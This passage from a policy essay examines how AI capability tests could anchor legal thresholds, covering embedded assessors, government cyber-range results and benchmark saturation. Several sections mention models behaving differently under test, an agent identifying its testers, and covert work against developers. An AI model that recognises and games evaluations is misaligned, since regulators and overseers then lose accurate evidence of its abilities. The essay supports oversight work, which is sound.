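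Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. American regulators then spent more than a year pressing the company for an explanation. In September 2015, it admitted what it had done, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) threatened not to approve its next diesel models.

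American and European law already banned such "defeat devices", so regulators mainly changed how they checked cars. The EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet. The EU added road tests to the laboratory test from 2017. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

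The closest AI equivalent of a road test is the model's record of real work. If a company reports that its model fails long programming tasks, but its own engineers rely on the model for such tasks, the regulator has good reason to doubt the score. This check wouldn't work for weapons skills, because the company should have no record of using the model for them.

The ban on defeat devices is harder to copy in AI law. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized the emissions test, but a model can learn to act differently during tests without anyone intending it. A law that banned only deliberate deception would miss this, so it would also need to require companies to look for such differences and report them.

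### Assessors inside the company

A regulator can buy a car to test it, but can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. In 2026 two developers voluntarily gave outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's first assessment under close access took eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

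The access mattered in a dispute about a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

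Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it sounded firmer than the private analysis, and only someone who had read both could have pointed that out.

The public still had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. A year earlier, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions to a different report small and reasonable. A law could let companies redact the public version but require them to give the regulator everything.

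OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and the company announced four embedded assessors in November:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
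| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). None of the four has the job of checking whether a model crosses a capability threshold. The limit on Transluce would be serious for a legal trigger, because a developer's most capable model may be an internal one.

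Apollo's agreement has a better rule on redaction. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI declined. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of management but is not a regulator.

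Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily deter someone who knows a score is wrong. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

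Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole approach. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A statute could fix the last problem by giving assessors a right of access, and it could hold them to the conflict-of-interest rules that bind financial auditors. But strict rules would shrink the already small pool of qualified assessors.

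### Surprise, candour and penalties

Unannounced tests make it harder for a company to prepare a special version. A regulator could ask for a randomly chosen checkpoint, or for the most capable internal model on a date the company does not know in advance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step towards this, because METR assessed participating companies' most capable internal models without tying the exercise to a release. But a model may still recognise a test that the company did not expect. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent in a closed test environment that identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

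A duty of candour would require developers to disclose relevant facts that tests miss. METR already uses an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about facts that could make a result misleading. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the GPT-5 results. For Claude Opus 4, METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the work behind it. A law could require a senior executive to sign such answers, which should cover every version tested, every result and any training that affected the relevant skill.

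Existing law provides some safeguards. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger. The EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission can fine a provider that gives it misleading information.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it counts as large. A few weeks of sales could easily be worth more. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be at least $15 million for such a company, and far more for the leading developers. Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion in the United States, where two of its employees also went to prison.

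## What have government institutes' tests shown?

A regulator depends less on a developer's honesty if a public body tests the model. The most relevant bodies are UK AISI, CAISI in the United States and the EU's AI Office. UK AISI and CAISI have published many results but cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The AI Office has that power but has published very little testing of its own.

### Powers and access

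UK AISI is a research organization within a government department (UK AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). No statute obliges developers to cooperate with it, though leading ones do. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, and UK AISI published its results on 1 December. So testing can finish before release, but a law that restricted release would need the institute to report to a regulator within days.

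The Trump administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence" and has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, its parent agency, describes the center as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, a role that gives it no power to compel a company that declines. The administration has asked companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It completed a voluntary framework for testing these models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

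CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and that the agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A company contesting a test result in court could use all of this to argue that politics had influenced the result.

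Article 92 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models applies to these powers too. Apart from its part in the joint exercises, the office appears to have published no test results for any model.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
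|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Disputed |
| Main subjects | Hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomy | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, reasoning | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, tested mostly by companies |
| Published tools | Testing software, some benchmarks | Mostly guidance | Code of Practice |
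| Legal effect of a result | None directly | None directly | Could support a designation, an order or a fine |

In 2025, UK AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and software for running AI agents in closed environments.

A British or American test result could still gain legal force indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework requires certain safeguards above a capability threshold, a government test could help prove that its model had crossed it.

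### Questions, plans and human volunteers

The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, such as designing molecules and planning their synthesis. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally got about 50% right, and the best scored about 67%. By the earlier formula, a score of 67% on 600 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so DualChem could place most models above or below a threshold with some confidence.

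The meaning of that line is much less clear. Scale's researchers wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but answering chemistry questions doesn't show that a novice could follow the answers in a laboratory. They also found that models usually answered questions even after recognizing them as potentially harmful. This finding is about safeguards, so a capability trigger would have to count it separately from the accuracy score.

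Expert-graded tasks are closer to real work than multiple-choice tests are. A model, or a person using one, writes a plan for a laboratory procedure, and specialists judge whether it would work. They can catch a fatal flaw in the plan that those tests would miss, but experts are expensive and sometimes disagree.

Only a study with human volunteers measures uplift directly, by comparing the results of people who use a model with those of people who have only the internet. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI reported that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus from scratch. It also found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. These are probably the most worrying biology results that a government has published. But a person who can write a feasible plan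 may still lack the skill or materials to carry it out.

The United States has no settled method for such studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a first draft of guidance on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

### CAISI's comparisons of models

CAISI's best-known evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. NIST reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine used questions that developers could not have trained on, including a software test that CAISI built itself. CAISI concluded that the model was the most capable Chinese model to date and about eight months behind the leading American ones.

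This kind of result suits the EU's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, though the Commission would still have to decide whether a model eight months behind "matches" the most advanced ones. The figure is almost useless for a law that targets a fixed danger.

CAISI also assesses particular dangers. It concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. A careful official can defend that wording, but a company could not easily get a yes-or-no answer from it.

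Coverage also varies between assessments. NIST's CAISI estimated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the models it was compared with were tested on more tasks in more areas. CAISI reported a wider margin of error for Kimi K3. A statute would need every model to be given the same test.

### The simulated networks

UK AISI's short hacking tasks are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also builds simulated company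 networks, called cyber ranges.

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended test network in which its designers planted a way in. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Its attempts reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. That version of Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint later completed the attacks on both networks.

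| Network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

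Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the newer checkpoint's better result on The Last Ones could be partly luck.

The results on Zero Energy are far more decisive. This network simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers planted no route in for attackers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on each machine.

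The models started on a computer connected to the network, without login credentials for its Windows systems. UK AISI told them to take over the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, and gave no further guidance. The models came up with theories and tested them, writing new tools or fixing broken ones as they went. No model had worked this way in UK AISI's earlier networks.

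GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance (0.78^12) of succeeding twelve times in a row, and a less reliable model would have a lower chance.

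The conditions limit what the result proves about other networks:

- The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No human or AI defenders watched for intruders or responded to them.
- A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off, because it worked badly on simulated machines.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
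- An error in the router's set-up let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the error effectively let the models start as intruders with a foothold. Other conditions may have made the task harder, since the network had no cloud services or users, which left fewer ways in, and the models had no internet access. UK AISI considers the result a minimum because a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide could improve it.

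### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April and says it supports OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this top level if it can do either of two things. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Solving Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

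Another tester, Irregular, reported more cautious findings. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score on Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, but says the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The model scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy could not test evasion in the same way, because nobody was monitoring. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better defended, but if a law used "hardened" without defining it, each side could cite the tester it preferred.

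### How a court might read the result

If a statute copied OpenAI's second criterion and a regulator relied on Zero Energy to show that GPT-6.2 Astra met it, the regulator could easily prove that the model had only a high-level goal. The regulator could also cite the model's original research as evidence of a new attack, although the company could ask how new an attack has to be.

The regulator would have the most trouble defending the phrase "from start to finish", because the router error let the models skip the outer defences. Its best reply would be that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if Sol could also skip them, the error alone did not make the network easy. But this would show only that the remaining work was hard. The company could still fairly say that nobody had tested whether its model could get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the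 next version.

The company would also dispute "hardened", pointing to the missing updates and the lack of defenders. I expect a judge would care more about whether the statute or a regulation had specified these features in advance than about which expert had the better definition.

Switching off the safeguards is right when testing for a legal trigger based on what a model can do, but it is a serious problem if the regulator wants to block a public release, because the public gets a different version. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9, OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of Astra for approved security users. A court reviewing a ban would want tests of the released version too.

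The result would therefore probably justify a duty to report, test further or protect the model against theft. It would be a weak basis for keeping a product off the market, at least until the institute repeats the test without the router error. The official response so far has been advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which has urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

### The closest thing to an official test

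UK AISI's collection of short hacking tasks comes closest to a repeatable official test for a specific danger. It has a fixed scaffold and token budget, and the institute has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks. It is weakest on long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for them. CAISI's evaluations come closer to a repeatable official test for the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, provided that every model is tested on the same benchmarks.

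Neither test has an official pass mark, and neither institute can insist on testing a model. The AI Office could supply the legal power, but it would have to adopt a test and defend a threshold as its own. The biology and chemistry tests are further from official use because the link between a good answer and a successful weapon is uncertain.

Zero Energy is better evidence of danger than any of these, but it is a single network that took five months to build. UK AISI has published results on it only for OpenAI's models, and no second institute appears to have repeated the tests. Repeating them would be cheap compared with building the network. At the median price, another twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, and a second institute could run them with the router fixed.

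## What happens to a threshold when models outgrow the test?

A hard test can become easy before a legislature amends the law that relies on it. A test is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions designed to be hard for AI. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

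*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a reasoning benchmark as solved once a model reached 80%. By that standard, at least one family of models had solved nearly every benchmark released before 2025. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro as "legacy" tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* guide. GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro are two of the four benchmarks in the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the European Commission in 2025.

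How many tests are saturated depends on the definition. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best and fifth-best scores on each:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the gap between the top models could easily be chance. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. But the index depends on how the formula counts questions. If a test has 500 questions and the two scores are 95% and 92%, the index is about 0.85. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, which is about 22 here. If we count all 500, the index falls to about 0.02. A law that retired a test "once saturated" would have to specify how to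 calculate saturation.

### Two ways a threshold fails

A legal threshold can still work after models saturate the test. Even if the test cannot rank the top five models, it can show that all five score above 50%, and if that level of ability is dangerous, the law is working as intended.

The first failure is that the threshold comes to cover too many models. If a lawmaker chose 50% to pick out a few leading models, better training brings that score within reach of cheaper models every year, until almost every model passes it. Hobbhahn and colleagues' example threshold of 0.99 was the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while a model that gets 90% on all four of their benchmarks scores about 3.9. A regulator using that threshold today would spend much of its time on models that nobody considers advanced.

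The legislature might respond by adding a higher tier with stricter duties for the strongest models. The second failure is that a test near its ceiling cannot show which models belong in that tier. A perfect score on the same formula is only 4.9, which leaves little room above today's models.

METR ran into this problem in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a law had imposed stricter duties at 24 hours, neither the company nor the regulator could have proved which side of the threshold the model was on.

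### The supercomputer limits

The US export controls on supercomputers, mentioned earlier, show how long a failing measure can stay in force. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the machines could help to design weapons. It measured them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a figure calculated from a computer's design. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limits, which rose almost a thousandfold in ten years:

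| Year | Licence required above, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | Measure abandoned |

(The table leaves out two smaller increases between 1996 and August 2000.)

Ordinary computers drove these changes. By 2004 most new desktop machines ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

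MTOPS was also failing as a measure. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that it had become a poor basis for export controls. Five years later GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Its *Export Controls* (2000) called the measure outdated and invalid.

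Congress made the threshold harder to drop in 1997, when it wrote the 2,000 MTOPS level into law. The President had to justify any increase to Congress, then wait six months (later 60 days) for it to take effect. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls, citing the lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the law required it.

The replacement came in April 2006, more than ten years after the critical study. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a measure that counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave more weight to the specialized processors that mattered most for national security. In the same document, the Bureau admits that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" an old 500 MTOPS level elsewhere in the regulations while they raised the main limit. A law that uses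 a test score in several places could easily go wrong in the same way.

With a better measure, officials still had to decide where to set the limit, and the auditors could not find a documented basis for the new figure, 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials had licensed 29 computers since 2002 only with extensive conditions, and that 28 of them no longer needed a license under the new limit. Within a few years governments had to raise the limit again.

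### Revising on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to require regular reviews of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require one every two years, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would require one every six months. Two years is a very long time in this field, but six months leaves companies little time to plan.

A legislature could instead write the expected growth into the law. Between 1994 and 2002 the MTOPS limit doubled about every 14 months on average, so an automatic increase at that rate would have avoided several rounds of argument. AI progress is harder to predict. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and seven weeks later she guessed more than 100 hours. A legislature that had written the January figure into law would have had reason to doubt it by March. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported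 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, so officials may struggle to tell whether any planned increases are still right.

A review schedule also sets only when officials must reconsider the threshold, not what evidence should change it. The 1997 law was meant to settle this by requiring the President to address every military use of computers at the new level. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known uses. A review clause therefore needs a consequence for a poor review, such as keeping the old threshold until the regulator publishes reasoning that outsiders can check.

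### New questions on the same scale

A regulator can replace easy questions with harder ones, but this changes what a score means. The best model scores 12% on the GDPx benchmark (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). If a law applied to models scoring above 60% and the regulator switched to this test without lowering the threshold, the law would no longer apply to any model.

Exam boards face the same problem every year, because a new exam is never exactly as hard as the last one. One solution is to put some of the same questions in both exams. Suppose this year's candidates do exactly as well as last year's on the shared questions, but average 5 points less on the rest. The groups are equally able, so the new exam must be harder. The board then lowers the pass mark, an adjustment statisticians call equating.

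Equating is easier with AI models, because the same model can take both versions without getting tired or remembering the first. Suppose a regulator runs a group of reference models on both. They average 70% on the old version and 50% on the new one, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of their scores) is 10 points on the old version and 15 on the new. An old threshold of 60% is one standard deviation below the average, so the new threshold should be too:

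50 + (15 ÷ 10) × (60 − 70) = 35%

A model that scores 35% on the new version would then count as having the ability that 60% used to represent.

Converting scores between an old and a new version of a test works only if both versions test the same ability. METR's November update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the scale, because METR rates each task by how long it takes a person. But a model could be excellent at well-defined programming and poor at choosing what to research, and no formula can convert a score for one into a score for the other.

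The regulator also has to start moving the threshold to a new version before the old test saturates. If every strong model scores 97% on the old version, the regulator cannot use their results to work out where a higher threshold belongs on the new one. Small errors also add up, because the regulator bases each version's threshold on the one before. A regulator could limit this drift by keeping a few early models and testing them on every new version.

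Contamination is a particular danger for shared questions. If newer models saw those questions in training, they look stronger than they are, and the new questions look harder than they are. The regulator would then set the new threshold too low and cover weaker models than legislators intended.

Keeping the questions secret helps against this, but it may not stop a test from becoming too easy. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. The evidence is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. But the result makes sense, since a model can improve at a kind of task without seeing the questions. The study found stronger evidence that tests with more questions stay useful for longer.

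Stricter scoring can also extend a test's life. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models groups of four closely related simple problems. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but solved all four problems in a group only 85.8% of the time on average. This stricter score would suit a law about reliability, but not one about hacking, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

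### Relative thresholds

A law could avoid most of this maintenance by comparing models with each other. It might cover any model at least as capable as the best model of a year earlier. The threshold would then rise without a new rule, as it does under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

The comparison still needs a test that can tell the leading models apart. On a saturated benchmark, a mediocre model's score may be statistically indistinguishable from the best model's, so it would count as a match. A company's duties would also depend on what its rivals build, including models they have not announced.

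The bigger weakness, which the EU's definition shares, is that a dangerous model can leave the category without changing. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's hardest simulated network in November 2026. If progress continues, a one-year rule would probably stop covering it by the end of 2027, even though it could still take over the same network.

The MTOPS limits were relative thresholds in practice. Officials set the August 2000 limit of 28,000 just above the 26,000 they expected from widely available machines early the next year. All 172 military uses that GAO counted could run at or below that limit.

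A licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent computer elsewhere, and the same may be true of an AI model once anyone can download an equally capable one. But a relative threshold stops covering a model once better ones exist, whether or not the public can misuse those better models. If they are closed and well protected, the older model becomes the easiest route to the dangerous ability just as the law stops requiring its developer to protect it.

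*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a law that would cover a model only until the regulator is familiar with its abilities and risks. US chemicals law makes a similar distinction between new substances and those already on an official list. This approach would suit a duty to investigate, but a regulator can fully understand a danger and still need the company to guard against it.

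### Thresholds set by the harm

A threshold based on harm would stay the same when rival models improve. If a model can help a novice make a virus, the duty to keep that help from the public should last as long as the ability does.

The 1995 supercomputer study recommended something similar, with limits based on militarily important uses, but officials never had the evidence to do it properly. A later study for the government could not establish which countries were able to use the computers for which purposes, and in 2006 the Defense Department told GAO that analysing every military use was impractical. Market availability was much easier to look up, so officials largely based the limits on that. An AI regulator without good evidence about harm would face the same pressure to follow the market.

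The other drawback is that the number of covered models keeps growing, so a duty that five large companies can afford may eventually fall on hundreds of small ones. If the danger is still real, though, making compliance cheaper, for example by sharing tested safeguards, is a better response to that growth than raising the threshold.

Some harm thresholds should still change. Defenders fix software flaws and improve their networks, so a model's ability to break into a typical 2026 network may indicate much less danger in 2029. The regulator should then update the test network to match current defences. The law should require the regulator to show whether it is changing a threshold because defences have improved or because a better model has arrived.

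### How long a rule change takes

To change a regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this takes from several months to several years. The rule usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

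The supercomputer rules give a realistic idea of how long changes take when other governments are involved. The United States proposed the 0.75 limit to its partners in April 2005, and it took effect a year later. Governments agreed to raise that limit in December 2009, but the President did not report to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

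The EU's formal procedure is shorter. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Article 97 of the AI Act gives the European Parliament and the governments in the Council three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. Deciding to act takes longer. The compute threshold was still unchanged more than a year after France and Germany pushed for a higher one.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, one company would release four or five models during a rule change that took a year. According to Cotra, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If that trend continued, the best models would handle tasks almost four times as long by the time the rule took effect.

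Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or by exempting some changes from notice and comment. Replacing test questions is a good candidate for an exemption if the law fixes the equating method in advance and the regulator publishes the reference models' results. The required level of ability would stay the same, so companies would lose little by not being consulted. Changing that level is a policy decision, so public comment is worth the delay.

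## Could a combined index or a task-length measure be written into law?

Single benchmarks quickly stop being useful, so two research groups have built scales meant to last longer. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Either scale can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, and some people have already proposed attaching duties to particular ECI values.

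### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, used 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Simply averaging the results would be misleading, because few models have been run on the same benchmarks, and 60% on a hard benchmark can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and each model has an ability C. The expected score is:

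Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope is steep when its questions are about equally hard, because scores then climb quickly from near 0% to near 100% as ability rises.

A hypothetical model with an ability of 160 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, but 27% on one with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2. Real data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini an index value of about 142, and the model got 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

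Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through a third that shares benchmarks with both. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

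The formula determines only the differences between models' abilities. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale has no maximum. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 169.

### Problems with the index as a legal line

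Epoch AI fits all the data at once, so a new model or benchmark can slightly shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed. If a law set its threshold at 160, a company's model could move from 159.8 to 160.1, and the company could acquire new duties, because a rival published a test result.

A regulator could prevent this by freezing the difficulties and slopes for a stated period. A company could then run the listed benchmarks and calculate its own score before release. But frozen values do not stay useful for long once models score near the top of a test, because small gains there change the estimated ability too much. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150, raising a score from 73% to 76% adds about 1.5 points to the estimated ability, while raising it from 95% to 97% adds more than 5, even though those two extra percentage points could come from luck or a better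 prompt.

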